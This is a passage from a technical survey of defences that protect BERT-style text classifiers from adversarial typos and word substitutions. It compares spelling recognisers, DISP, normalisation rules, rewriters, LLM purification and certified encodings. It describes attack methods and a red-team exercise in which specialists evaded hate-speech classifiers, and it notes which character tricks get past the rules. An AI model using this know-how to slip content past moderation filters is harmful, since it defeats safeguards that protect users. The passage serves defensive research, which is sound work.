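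This comparison covers only three recognisers, and the pattern has an exception. For a classifier that read both whole words and letters, pass-through and the neutral word tied at 61.5%, although pass-through was almost three times as sensitive. The combined test may also have used only 200 reviews, since every score for BERT with a corrector is a multiple of half a percentage point and the code has an option to test on 200. In that case, the gap between the neutral word and the background model for BERT would be four reviews. Still, the neutral word beat the background model for all four kinds of classifier, with one edit and with two, so the ranking is probably right for these reviews.

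A recogniser that replaced every word with "a" would have the lowest possible sensitivity, but it would remove the words the classifier needs. Pruthi and colleagues therefore recommend keeping both sensitivity and word errors low, though they found that lowering one often raises the other.

### A second task and a second recogniser

Replacing unknown words with "a" does little harm in film reviews, where a few strong adjectives often determine the label. Pruthi and colleagues also tested BERT on deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases. On 200 pairs, its accuracy fell from 89.0% to 60.0% with one edit and 31.0% with two. Adding the recogniser with the neutral word kept accuracy at 82.5% in both cases, but lowered clean accuracy to 84.0% because the recogniser replaced some correctly spelled names. If two sentences are about competing companies and both names become "a", the classifier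 can no longer use the names to tell the sentences apart.

Pass-through was the better choice here. It kept clean accuracy at 89.0% and scored 84.5% with one edit and 81.5% with two. The neutral word, with its low sensitivity, scored only one point higher against two edits, a difference of two sentence pairs out of 200, and five points lower on clean text. A developer would have to choose the fallback separately for each task.

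Clean accuracy shows only the net effect of a corrector's mistakes. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), which tests language models on altered French text, counts the answers that correction repairs separately from those it breaks, and also applies the correction to the unaltered inputs. A developer could use counts like these to see how many users get a wrong answer only because of the corrector.

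Pruthi and colleagues suggested that one recogniser could serve several tasks, but they did not test this, because they trained a new recogniser for the paraphrase task on that task's own text. Jones and colleagues describe the recogniser as "trained once, then reused across different tasks", but they also trained a new one for each task in their experiment, where its average accuracy fell to 35.3% once the attacker could put a typo in every word. The closest thing to a test of reuse is the background model working alone, which had learned from a different collection of reviews and still got fewer words wrong than the specialised recogniser with pass-through (8.7% against 10.2%). But both collections were about films, so this is weak evidence for reuse on other kinds of text.

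Training a new recogniser takes little compute and no hand-labelled data, because a program adds typos to ordinary text and the original words serve as the right answers. The version by Sakaguchi and colleagues reached 90% accuracy within an hour on an ordinary processor. This defence still requires training on perturbed text, but it trains a much smaller network instead of the task model.

The choice of artificial typos also matters when training a recogniser. Jayanthi, Pruthi and Neubig (2020), in *NeuSpell*, trained semi-character recognisers on different kinds of noise and tested them on nearly 70,000 real misspellings, mostly from essays by learners of English. The recogniser corrected 64.2% of them after training on random letter changes, and 76.0% after training on noise built from lists of real misspellings and a search engine's logs.

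Jayanthi and colleagues also added word vectors from the language model ELMo to give the recogniser more information about context, and repeated the film-review attacks. Against two edits, the accuracy of the whole-word classifier rose from 52.4% to 58.0%, but that of the classifier using both words and letters fell from 56.5% to 54.5%. Better recognition again brought only an uneven gain in robustness. The larger recogniser also took 15.8 milliseconds per sentence on a graphics processor, compared with 2.8 for the original. The recogniser still does poorly on kinds of typo it was not built for, including the look-alike letters, phonetic spellings and missing spaces that Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021) tested in *BERT-Defense*.

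## Detecting and replacing perturbed words

Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser passes every word through a fixed vocabulary, so it sometimes replaces correct words. *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) introduces DISP, which first decides which words look wrong and changes only those. DISP is meant to undo word replacements as well as typos, and to protect any classifier without retraining it.

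### How DISP repairs a sentence

DISP works in three steps:

1. A detector built on BERT reads the text and labels each token as perturbed or not.
2. For each flagged token, a second BERT reads the two tokens on either side, with a blank in the middle. From this context it predicts an embedding, a vector of 300 numbers that stands for the missing word.
3. A nearest-neighbour search finds the known word whose vector is closest to the prediction, and that word replaces the flagged token.

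Words with similar meanings have similar vectors, so the search often returns a near-synonym instead of the original word. Zhou and colleagues assume that a near-synonym is good enough for a classifier. In the film review "Mr. Tsai is a very orignal artist in his medium", DISP replaced "orignal" with "imaginative", and the classifier correctly labelled the review positive.

DISP did worse on "a painfulily funtny ode to gbad behavior". It restored "painfully" but turned "funtny" into "silly" and "gbad" into "one", and the classifier labelled the favourable review negative. The words around "funtny" were also misspelled, which made the context less useful. In another review, "My reaction in a word: disapponitment", DISP replaced the last word with "that", and the classifier labelled the review positive. Most readers would recognise "disappointment" from its letters, but the second BERT can't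 use them because DISP hides the flagged word from it.

### A spell-checker does better on typos

Zhou and colleagues tested DISP on SST-2, a collection of short sentences from film reviews. They made 50 altered versions of each test sentence and picked one that changed the prediction, or the one with the lowest confidence if none did. This attack is much weaker than that of Pruthi and colleagues, who tried every allowed edit.

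Three kinds of alteration were typos. The other two replaced a word with a random one or with one that had a similar vector. Such replacements often destroy the meaning: in the paper's examples, "moviemaking at its best" becomes "moviemaking at its aggrandize" or "moviemaking at its way". The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Defence | Clean | Added letter | Missing letter | Swap | Random word | Similar word | All attacks |
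|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 65.0 | 65.4 | 67.7 | 53.9 | 65.6 | 63.5 |
| Spelling correction | 91.7 | 90.8 | 81.9 | 88.4 | 59.9 | 70.0 | 78.2 |
| Data augmentation | 91.7 | 80.7 | 80.7 | 82.1 | 73.9 | 76.8 | 78.9 |
| Adversarial training | 91.9 | 81.9 | 81.8 | 80.3 | 69.4 | 76.5 | 77.9 |
| DISP | 92.3 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 83.0 | 77.7 | 77.8 | 80.8 |
| Spelling correction, then DISP | 92.0 | 91.3 | 86.8 | 90.6 | 77.8 | 78.5 | 85.0 |

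DISP's lead over spelling correction comes entirely from attacks that replace whole words. On the three kinds of typo, spelling correction averages 87.0% and DISP 82.9%. The two work best together, since spelling correction uses a word's letters and DISP uses its context.

Better replacements alone would not make DISP as accurate as the spell-checker on added letters. When Zhou and colleagues put the true word in every position that DISP had flagged, accuracy rose from 82.8% to 87.7%, three points below the spell-checker. The detector had missed 11% of the words with an added letter, while the spell-checker missed 6%. The spell-checker also changed many correct words, but in these short sentences that lowered its clean accuracy by only about half a point.

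False alarms do more harm in long texts. On IMDb, whose film reviews average 262 words, only about 4% of the words the spell-checker flagged for correction were perturbed, and the spell-checker lowered clean accuracy from 94.3% to 91.9%. Under attack, accuracy was 85.7% with no defence, 93.1% with DISP alone and 90.9% with DISP and the spell-checker combined.

On IMDb, DISP recovered 86% of the lost accuracy despite finding only 42% of the perturbed words, which is suspiciously good. The alterations may have fooled BERT only in one exact wording, so that changing a few other words was enough to undo the effect. If so, an attacker who searched for alterations that fool DISP and the classifier together could do much more damage. Zhou and colleagues do not make clear whether their own search included DISP.

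In another test, BERT judged whether sentences were acceptable English. Attacks cut its accuracy from 85.2% to 12.1%, and DISP raised it to 55.0%. But a typo or a random word can make a good sentence unacceptable, so some of the answers counted as errors may have been right.

### Keeping the letters

*FiRo* (Nguyen and Chen, 2023) uses both spelling and context to correct words. For each word, it considers only vocabulary words within one edit of what the user typed, which leaves fewer than 100 candidates out of 100,000. It then picks the candidate that best fits the typed word and its immediate neighbours. It can therefore change "disapponitment" to "disappointment" but never to "that". It ignores words further away so that a typo in one place cannot disturb corrections elsewhere.

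BERT's average accuracy over six classification tasks was higher with this corrector than with the word recogniser or adversarial training, at every noise level up to seven altered words. BERT did not need fine-tuning on corrected text. On about 53,000 real typos from GitHub, the corrector had an F1 score of 0.49, against 0.30 for the pass-through version of the recogniser.

An F1 of 0.49 still means many mistakes, and the method cannot correct a typo two edits away from the right word. Finding a bad word can be much easier than restoring the original. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* that a similar repair step, applied to prompts to large language models, recovered the original word only 67% to 70% of the time.

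### The detector needs perturbed text too

Zhou and colleagues present DISP as the first defence for text that does not require retraining the model. This is true of the classifier, but somebody has to train the detector, and it learns from adversarial examples that the developers sample afresh in every epoch. Their adversarial-training baseline did the same thing to the classifier itself. DISP therefore moves the burden of perturbed data to another model, which is also a BERT. (The second BERT, which predicts the replacements, needs only ordinary text.)

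Generating the data takes little computation because the sampling is random, but running DISP takes a lot. Every text has to pass through the detector before it reaches the classifier, which roughly doubles the computation when the classifier is a BERT of the same size as the detector. Each flagged word also adds a short run of the second BERT.

Reusing DISP across datasets would spread the work of training it. When Zhou and colleagues trained it on IMDb and used it on SST-2, it scored 80.1%, almost as high as the version trained on SST-2. That is encouraging, but both datasets consist of film reviews and the attacks were of the same five kinds.

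### Rules instead of training

Some alterations are regular enough that a program can reverse them with fixed rules, without any training. *Adversarial Text Normalization* (Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov, 2022) describes a tool of this kind, built at Meta for classifiers that detect hate speech and misinformation. The Adversarial Text Normalizer deletes surplus punctuation and spaces inside words, maps decorative or foreign characters back to the letters they resemble, and fills in censored words from a list of common insults. It processes about 77 texts per second on an ordinary processor. If users invent a new trick, an engineer can add a rule without collecting data or retraining a model.

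Bitton and colleagues tested it on five hate-speech classifiers that had already learned from adversarial examples written by people. The average score on the unaltered test set was 74.1. These are the averages on altered text:

| Alteration | Without normaliser | With normaliser |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible (zero-width) characters | 46.5 | 74.3 |
| Decorative fonts | 49.9 | 73.6 |
| Look-alike Unicode letters | 55.5 | 73.5 |
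| Punctuation inside words | 48.5 | 57.9 |
| Extra spaces | 48.3 | 51.7 |
| Keyboard look-alikes, such as "@" for "a" | 53.9 | 54.2 |
| Ordinary typos | 59.6 | 59.6 |

The normaliser almost completely repairs the first three kinds of damage, which adversarial training had not prevented. On a second test set, invisible characters cut one of these classifiers' scores from 49.5 to 0.6, and the normaliser restored it in full. The rules don't help at all with ordinary typos, since no fixed rule can map "texht" to "text" without a dictionary. Bitton and colleagues left dictionaries out because any method that needs knowledge of words would take too much computation.

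Bitton and colleagues also asked security specialists at Meta to get hate speech past the classifiers. The specialists first used tricks they had seen online, then received the normaliser's code so they could look for gaps. On the resulting 98 texts, the average score was 39.5 without the normaliser and 41.3 with it, a difference of fewer than two texts. This result doesn't support the paper's claim of "sufficient robustness gains" against such attackers. Many of the texts contained typos and keyboard look-alikes, which the rules don't cover, and an attacker who knows the rules can always use a change they don't cover.

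They advise combining the two defences, using rules for character-level tricks and retraining for changes in wording. The order matters when combining them. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-generated text, reports that normalising the training texts removes the altered examples from which the detector would have learned. The detector's final version trains on raw text and normalises only when in use.

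Rules of this kind are still in use. *Baszta* (2026), a safety classifier for Polish, has a similar component that also undoes repeated letters and digits used as letters. Six kinds of alteration lowered its average F1 score from 0.496 to 0.405, and the rules raised it to 0.473. With the rules, the share of changed predictions fell from 8.7% to 3.0%. The paper calls the test "a partly closed loop" because its authors wrote both the alterations and the rules that reverse them.

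### Rewriting the whole text

*Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (Gupta, Blum and colleagues, 2023) drops the separate detector. Its system, ATINTER, uses T5, a model that turns one text into another, to rewrite every input before it reaches the classifier. In one example, an attacker had changed "an already thin story boils down to" into "an already lean story boiled down to", and ATINTER restored the original.

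To train ATINTER, Gupta and colleagues ran an attack called TextFooler on the whole training set. TextFooler replaces words one at a time, and each replacement lowers the classifier's confidence in the right answer. ATINTER learns to turn every intermediate version back into the original text, and to copy unaltered text.

Like DISP, this moves the data burden, but the burden is much heavier than DISP's because the examples come from a search. TextFooler needed about 95 queries per sentence on the SST-2 test set. At that rate, the 67,000 training examples would take more than six million queries, about twice as many as in the MORPHEUS search that Tan and colleagues judged far too slow.

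The attacks used for testing had no limit on the number of queries. The table gives the share of initially correct SST-2 sentences that survived each attack, in per cent. TextFooler replaces words, DeepWordBug changes letters and TextBugger does both:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 | 4.8 | 31.3 | 18.6 |
| Adversarial training | 88.4 | 5.7 | 23.1 | 10.1 |
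| ATINTER | 92.0 | 24.0 | 40.5 | 25.3 |

ATINTER lowers clean accuracy only slightly and gives some protection against misspellings, although it was trained only on replaced words. DeepWordBug still succeeds on three-quarters of the sentences. ATINTER's scores are far below DISP's 80.8% on the same collection, but it faced much stronger attacks than DISP did, where the attacker chose among 50 samples. Gupta and colleagues wanted to include DISP in their comparison but could not get its code to run.

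A larger rewriter gives better protection. ATINTER with 60 million parameters did slightly worse against DeepWordBug than no defence. When the rewriter had 3 billion parameters, 54.8% of the sentences survived the attack, but it was about 27 times the size of the BERT classifier it protects. Even the standard version, with 220 million parameters, raised the time per text to 95 milliseconds, compared with 22 for a defence that retrains the classifier.

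### How far a rewriter transfers

Gupta and colleagues also placed the rewriter trained to protect BERT on SST-2 in front of other classifiers. For RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, the share of sentences that withstood TextFooler attacks rose from 5.0% to 25.1%, a slightly larger gain than for BERT. Two smaller models gained about 15 points each.

They then tried it on other tasks, where the results were less even. The last column shows how a rewriter trained for the task itself performed:

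| Task | No defence | Rewriter from SST-2 | Rewriter trained for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (MR) | 10.7 | 29.3 | 21.1 |
| News topics (AG News) | 18.2 | 30.8 | 73.0 |
| Relation between two sentences (MultiNLI) | 1.1 | 2.8 | 16.1 |

The gain of nearly 13 points on news is evidence of transfer, since both the subject and the labels differed from those in the rewriter's training data. But a rewriter trained on news gained more than four times as much, at 55 points. On MultiNLI, the transferred rewriter made hardly any difference.

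The rewriter trained on SST-2 did better on MR than the one trained for MR, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to SST-2's larger size. Another possible reason is that SST-2's sentences come from the MR collection, so the rewriter may have been trained to restore some of the test sentences.

Generic training also gave some protection without any search. Gupta and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from Wikipedia, randomly replaced 15% of the words with similar ones, and trained a rewriter to restore the originals. On SST-2, this rewriter raised the share of examples surviving TextFooler from 4.8% to 9.6%, a quarter of the full system's gain. Adding this stage before the usual training raised the full system's share from 24.0% to 26.5%.

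### Asking a language model to clean the text

Large language models can already correct text, so developers can use one as the corrector without training anything. In *Adversarial Text Purification*, Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to correct text before it reached a BERT classifier of news topics. The TextFooler attack had cut the classifier's accuracy to 19.4%, and GPT-3.5's corrections raised it to 81.3%.

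The prompt, however, included the correct topic and an instruction to write a sentence that the classifier would label that way. A real service wouldn't know the correct topic, because finding it is the classifier's job. Without the instruction to aim for the correct label, accuracy was 78%. When the prompt contained only the altered text and a request to paraphrase it, accuracy was 52.7%, which is the safest estimate of how the method would perform in practice.

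That is still better than the 34.9% that Moraffah and colleagues quote for an earlier method, which blanks out random words and lets BERT fill them in. But they repaired texts that had fooled BERT on its own, so the attacker could not search for changes that would also get past the repair step. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) traces later work, including DiffuseDef, back to the fill-in method. DiffuseDef cleans the classifier's internal vectors instead of the text.

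*ExplainableGuard* (Guan, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that reasons step by step, without giving it the answer. The model checks the text for odd characters, words, structure and meaning, then writes a cleaned version and an explanation. GPT-3.5 classifies the result. On three tasks with short texts, the average attack success rate fell from 37.3% to 24.2% for one attack and from 42.9% to 24.3% for a stronger one. On long film reviews, it fell from 38.7% to 30.1%.

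The corrector changed "gurl" to "girl" and "long term gaol" to "long term goal", as a good context-aware spell-checker should. It also changed the end of a film review from "I hate the movie" to "I love the movie", because the rest of the review was favourable. An attacker had changed that word, but the corrector could also reverse the meaning of a review that was mixed to begin with. Guan and colleagues report results only for altered texts, so they don't show how often that happens.

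The explanations are not always reliable either. The system explained "gaol" as a homophone of "goal", but "gaol" is an old spelling of "jail" and is pronounced the same way. Guan and colleagues sampled 40 successful repairs, and for 72.5% of them, at least one of two human judges said they would trust the system on similar texts.

A corrector that decides whether a reviewer loved or hated a film is already performing the classifier's task. Guan and colleagues compared their system only with an undefended GPT-3.5. It would have been more informative to compare it with DeepSeek-Reasoner predicting the label directly, which takes one model instead of two and leaves the user's words unchanged.

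## Mapping words and their typos to shared codes

A spelling corrector has to guess which word the writer meant, and a wrong guess can mislead the classifier. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones and colleagues avoid the guess by giving a word and its typos the same code. If "at", "aet" and "aut" all reach the classifier as one code, an attacker gains nothing by choosing among them. The drawback is that some correctly spelled words must also share a code, because different words can turn into the same typo.

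The system encodes each word of a sentence $x$ separately:

$$f(x)=g(\alpha(x)),\qquad \alpha(x)=[\pi(x_1),\dots,\pi(x_L)]$$

Here $\pi$ is a fixed rule that assigns a code to every possible string, and $g$ is the task model, which learns from encoded sentences. Jones and colleagues let the attacker put one typo in every word by adding, dropping or replacing a letter or swapping two neighbours, as long as the first and last letters stay the same. Under these rules, "The movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 versions. An SST-2 sentence has about $10^{97}$ on average, or about 5 million if the attacker can change only two words. The encoding gives no guarantee against other typos, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues later used some of those to fool models that rely on it.

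### Stability and fidelity

An encoding has high *stability* if a sentence and all its perturbed versions usually get the same code, and high *fidelity* if a model trained on the codes still does well on clean text. Assigning every sentence the same code gives perfect stability but no fidelity, while leaving every string unchanged keeps all the information but gives no protection.

The two goals conflict when words share a typo. Adding a letter to "at" gives "aut", and so does dropping a letter from "aunt". If the two words have different codes, "aut" can match only one of them, so an attacker can change the code of the other by replacing it with "aut". If they share a code, the typo does no harm, but the model can't distinguish "at" from "aunt".

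The problem then spreads to other words. "Abet" can become "aet", which is also a typo of "at", or "abot", which is also a typo of "about". For complete stability, "at", "abet" and "about" all need the same code, even though "at" and "about" share no typo.

How much fidelity an encoding loses also depends on the task. Jones and colleagues give the example of the numbers 2 and 6, which can share a code if the task is to tell odd from even, but not if it is to find the remainder after dividing by three. They wanted one encoding for many tasks, so they tried to give all frequent words different codes.

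### From shared typos to clusters

Jones and colleagues started with the 100,000 most frequent words in a large collection of American English, leaving out any that were missing from a standard list of word vectors. They sorted this vocabulary into clusters and gave each cluster a code. A string outside the vocabulary gets the code of the most frequent word it could be a typo of, so "aet" gets the code of "at" rather than "abet". If it couldn't be a typo of any word in the vocabulary, it gets a special code for unknown strings.

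Let $\rho(w)$ be the frequency of word $w$ as a share of the total for the vocabulary, and $B_\pi(w)$ the set of codes that the word and its typos can get. The stability of a clustering $C$ is

$$\mathrm{Stab}(C)=-\sum_{w}\rho(w)\,|B_\pi(w)|$$

This is minus the average number of codes per word, so the best possible value is −1. The simpler of the two methods reaches −1 by linking every pair of words that share a typo. Words connected by a chain of links form a cluster, called a *connected component*. This method puts "at" and "about" in the same cluster.

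The other method, *agglomerative clustering*, also takes fidelity into account. It represents word $i$ by a vector $v_i$ with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and a cluster by the average $\mu$ of its words' vectors, weighted by frequency. With $c(i)$ as the cluster of word $i$, fidelity is

$$\mathrm{Fid}(C)=-\sum_{i}\rho(w_i)\,\lVert v_i-\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2$$

For two words with frequencies $p$ and $q$, sharing a code lowers fidelity by $2pq/(p+q)$. If each makes up 1% of the text, the loss is 0.01. If one makes up 1% and the other 0.01%, the loss is about fifty times smaller. This formula matches what happens in training. The shared code of "at" and "abet" nearly always stands for "at", so a model learns to treat it as "at" and makes mistakes only on "abet".

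The method then looks for clusters that maximise a weighted sum:

$$\Phi(C)=\gamma\,\mathrm{Fid}(C)+(1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{Stab}(C)$$

Each word starts in its own cluster. At every step, the program merges the two clusters whose union raises $\Phi$ most, and stops when no merge would raise $\Phi$. In the example, the program could leave "abet" with "at" and put "about" in a different cluster. "Abot" would get the code of "about", the more frequent word, so "about" would still have only one code. An attacker could change the code of "abet", but few sentences contain that word.

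A weight of $\gamma=0$ gives the connected components, and $\gamma=1$ gives every word its own code. On SST-2, raising $\gamma$ improved clean accuracy but widened the gap between clean and robust accuracy, so robust accuracy rose and then fell. Jones and colleagues chose $\gamma=0.3$, which gave the highest robust accuracy on the SST-2 development data.

BERT was pretrained on English text, so the most frequent word in each cluster served as its code. The code for unknown strings was the placeholder that stands for a hidden word during pretraining.

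### Counting codes instead of typos

Because $\pi$ encodes each word independently of its neighbours, the number of possible codes for a sentence is the product of the numbers for its words. If eight words of a ten-word sentence have one possible code each and the other two have two each, the sentence has four possible codes, however many spellings there are. Jones and colleagues ran the model on every possible code for each sentence. If the model is right on all of them, no allowed typo can cause an error, so they could measure robust accuracy directly instead of accuracy under one particular attack.

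With agglomerative clusters, 66% of the SST-2 sentences had a single possible code. The lowest share among the six tasks was 25%, but most examples in that task still had fewer than nine codes. Jones and colleagues counted the 0.009% of examples with more than 10,000 codes as errors without checking them.

They could also calculate accuracy when the attacker may change only a few words. Four typos per input were enough to lower average accuracy as much as a typo in every word did.

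This calculation would not work for the word recogniser of Pruthi and colleagues, because its output for a word also depends on the surrounding words. A typo in one word can change the output for another, so the calculation would have to cover whole sentences. Jones and colleagues accept that a perfect corrector would preserve more information than their encoding and be just as stable, but existing correctors make mistakes, and nobody can check every typo to find all their mistakes.

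### Bound propagation and why it fails on BERT

Before this encoding, researchers obtained guarantees by calculating how far a model's output could move. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, explain the method, called *interval bound propagation*. For each number in a word's vector, they find the smallest and largest value that any allowed replacement can produce. They then calculate the smallest and largest possible output of each layer from those of the layer before. For a layer that computes $Wx+b$ with $x$ between $l$ and $u$, the limits are

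$$W^+l+W^-u+b\quad\text{and}\quad W^+u+W^-l+b$$

where $W^+$ contains the positive weights and $W^-$ the negative ones. The last layer gives an upper limit $u^{\text{final}}$ on the loss. In training, the method minimises a mixture of the ordinary loss $L$ and this limit:

$$\min_\theta\sum_{(x,y)}\big[(1-\kappa)\,L(\theta,x,y)+\kappa\,u^{\text{final}}(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

The model learns to answer correctly and keep the limits narrow, without a search for adversarial examples. Jia and colleagues tested this on film reviews, letting an attacker replace words with similar ones. Models trained this way classified 75% of the attacked reviews correctly, compared with 35% after data augmentation and 8% after ordinary training.

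Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, applied the method to typos. Their attacker could replace up to three letters of a film-review sentence with neighbours on the keyboard. This allowed up to 1.4 million versions of a sentence, few enough to check them all. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a small convolutional network, which reads the text through a sliding window:

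| Training method | Clean | HotFlip search | Every allowed typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| Random typos | 79.8 | 37.8 | 13.7 |
| Adversarial training | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |
| Bound propagation | 74.2 | 73.1 | 73.1 |

The full check shows that adversarial training left two-thirds of the model's correct answers vulnerable to at least one typo, although it looks slightly better than bound propagation when judged by the HotFlip search alone. HotFlip missed, for example, that changing "seen" to "sern" in "you've seen them a million times" made a model classify the sentence as positive.

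Jones and colleagues could not use bound propagation on BERT because a typo can change the number of tokens, which leaves no fixed set of vectors to bound. BERT also uses a function that first falls and then rises, which makes the bounds hard to calculate. The bounds also become looser with every layer because interval arithmetic does not track how values depend on each other. If $a$ lies between 0 and 1, then $a-a$ is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives only the range −1 to 1. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried bound propagation on BERT with word substitutions, but the intervals grew exponentially with depth and gave no usable result.

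Guarantees calculated from a network's internals are still mostly limited to small models. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, cover added and dropped letters by bounding how much one edit can change the output. If the correct label leads by a margin $m$ and each edit reduces that lead by at most $G$, then $m/G$ edits, rounded down, are safe. Their best news-topic classifier labelled 74.80% of clean texts correctly. When they tried every single-letter edit, 62.07% of texts stayed correctly labelled, but the bound could prove this for only 38.80%. Computing the bound took about a hundredth of a second per text, while trying every edit took 29 seconds. Their classifier had one convolutional layer and read text letter by letter, and they say the method does not yet work with tokenisers or Transformers.

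Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, write that verification of Transformers "still remains at a very early stage". They tightened the limits for small Transformers, including a reduced version of BERT, but these limits cover small shifts in the word vectors rather than typos. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, obtained guarantees for texts of any length, using small models that read a text in order and keep a running summary. Their guarantees also cover changed vectors or synonyms, not typos.

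### Six tasks with a typo in every word

Jones and colleagues compared their encoding with three alternatives: BERT without a defence, BERT trained with four randomly misspelled copies of each example, and BERT behind the word recogniser, with "a" as the replacement for unknown words. These are averages over six tasks, in per cent:

| System | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
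| BERT | 86.2 | 6.6 | not known |
| Data augmentation | 83.1 | 12.2 | not known |
| Word recogniser | 78.2 | 35.3 | not known |
| Encoding, connected components | 72.7 | 70.6 | 70.0 |
| Encoding, agglomerative clusters | 76.1 | 73.4 | 71.3 |

The encoding with agglomerative clusters did far better than the alternatives, although it faced a stricter test. Its score of 71.3% accounts for every allowed typo, while the scores for the other systems come from a search that tried only a few typos per word.

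Even the recogniser's 35.3% is a poor result for these tasks. Five of them have two possible answers and one has three, so a program that ignored the text and always gave the commonest answer would average at least 47%, and no typo could affect it. The encoding is well above that level on average, but not on every task:

| Task | BERT, clean | Encoding, clean | Encoding, robust |
|---|---|---|---|
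| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 93.8 | 83.1 | 80.7 |
| Do two news sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 80.9 |
| Do two questions mean the same? (QQP) | 91.3 | 85.0 | 81.4 |
| How are two sentences related? (MNLI) | 84.6 | 69.1 | 62.8 |
| Does a sentence answer a question? (QNLI) | 88.6 | 76.6 | 71.9 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 71.1 | 59.2 | 49.8 |

On the last task, the encoding's robust accuracy is slightly worse than always giving the same answer. On film reviews, its robust accuracy of 80.7% is higher than even the clean accuracy of the convolutional networks that Huang, Stanforth and colleagues trained, largely because the encoding is used with BERT, a much better classifier.

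The drop in accuracy on clean text ranges from 4 points on news paraphrases to more than 15 on MNLI. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also found a drop when they rebuilt the encoding for film reviews, with clean accuracy of 83.94% compared with 92.43% for ordinary BERT.

The loss in clean accuracy depends on which typos the encoding has to cover. Jones and colleagues also built clusters for an attacker who can rearrange the middle letters of every word but not change them. Few words then have to share a code. Clean accuracy averaged 81.4%, and robust accuracy was the same because rearranging the letters never changes the code. Undefended BERT fell to 15.7% under a limited search. On film reviews, this protection lowered clean accuracy by only 0.6 points.

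### Who would accept the loss?

Losing ten points on clean text is worthwhile only if attacks are common. Suppose a share $q$ of the inputs comes from attackers and all errors are equally bad. The encoding and undefended BERT then do equally well when

$$86.2(1-q)+6.6q=76.1(1-q)+71.3q$$

which gives a $q$ of about 13%. Compared with the word recogniser, which also loses a lot on clean text in these tests, the encoding pays off at less than 6%. These figures apply to deliberate attacks. An accidental typo is much less likely to cause an error, so ordinary careless typing would not justify the loss.

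Most services for the general public would therefore do better without this encoding. A customer-service program that misunderstands many more correctly spelled questions is worse for nearly everyone who uses it. The encoding is also a problem for translation systems, which have to translate "aunt" and not whichever word represents its cluster.

Spam filters and moderation systems are better candidates, since a large share of the messages they process may come from attackers. But blocking an honest message can do more harm than letting some spam through, and nobody seems to have tested the encoding on spam. The encoding would be easier to accept in a system that only chooses which messages a human moderator should check, where a false alarm wastes a little of the moderator's time.

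These operators could also use a defence that loses less accuracy on clean text. Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) tested this defence, *CERT-ED*, on spam and unreliable news because attackers have a motive there. It makes many copies of a text, randomly deletes most of the words in each, classifies what remains with RoBERTa, and takes the most common label. If it deletes 90% of the words, the chance that a copy contains none of six altered words is $0.9^6$, or 53%. So if all the copies of the original text got the same label, most copies of the altered text will still get it. With seven altered words the chance falls to 48%, so this is no longer guaranteed.

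This method lowered clean accuracy from 98.02% to 97.81% on spam and from 93.47% to 88.26% on long film reviews. Its guarantee also covers added and deleted words, and it holds however badly a word is misspelled. But for half of the spam test messages, the guarantee covered six changed words or fewer, and the messages averaged 228 words, so an attacker can misspell more words than it covers. *AdaptDel* (2025), which varies the deletion rate, increased the average number of covered changes by more than 50%. The original method also needs far more computation than the encoding, which runs BERT once per text. Huang, Marchant and colleagues used 1,000 copies of a text for each prediction and another 4,000 to calculate the guarantee, which holds with 95% confidence.

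### One encoding for every task

In the notes to their code, Jones, Jia and colleagues describe how to build the clusters from a vocabulary list and a list of word frequencies, save them in a file, and load that file for each of the six tasks. The program works out each vocabulary word's possible typos, so nobody has to generate misspelled training examples. The clusters don't depend on the task, except that the researchers chose the weight $\gamma$ using film reviews.

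The task models are not reusable in the same way. Jones and colleagues fine-tuned a separate BERT on encoded text for each task. As with BITE, this adds little work for a new task, because a developer would have to fine-tune a model anyway.

Retraining is a bigger obstacle for a model already in use. *Finite-context Indexing of Restricted Output Space for NLP Models Facing Noisy Input* (2023) argues that retraining can be inconvenient or costly, especially as models grow, and favours correctors that developers can put in front of an existing model. A developer who later wanted to cover another kind of typo would have to rebuild the clusters and retrain every model that uses them.

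## Retesting the defences with fewer limits on the typos

Pruthi and colleagues tested their word recogniser against attackers who could make only certain kinds of typo, and Jones and colleagues also limited the typos when they tested their shared codes. In 2024, Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked both defences with Charmer, their method of searching for harmful character changes. Both defences helped with the limits in place, but every attack succeeded without them.

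### Five limits on the attacker

The retest combined the rules of the two earlier studies into five limits:

- The first letter of a word stays the same.
- The last letter stays the same.
- Words of fewer than four letters are off limits.
- Edits can involve only lowercase English letters, which rules out spaces and punctuation.
- Each word can have only one edit.

These limits are meant to keep every word recognisable, and they draw on the same reading research that inspired the recogniser. But the defences also rely on them. The recogniser encodes a word's first and last letters separately and discards the order of the letters in between, and the shared codes cover only the typos that Jones and colleagues planned for.

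In the retest, BERT classified film reviews from SST-2, and Charmer could make up to ten edits per sentence. All figures are percentages:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success within the limits | Attack success without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.43 | 96.65 | 100 |
| Word recogniser | 88.53 | 70.34 | 100 |
| Robust encoding | 83.94 | 0.96 | 100 |

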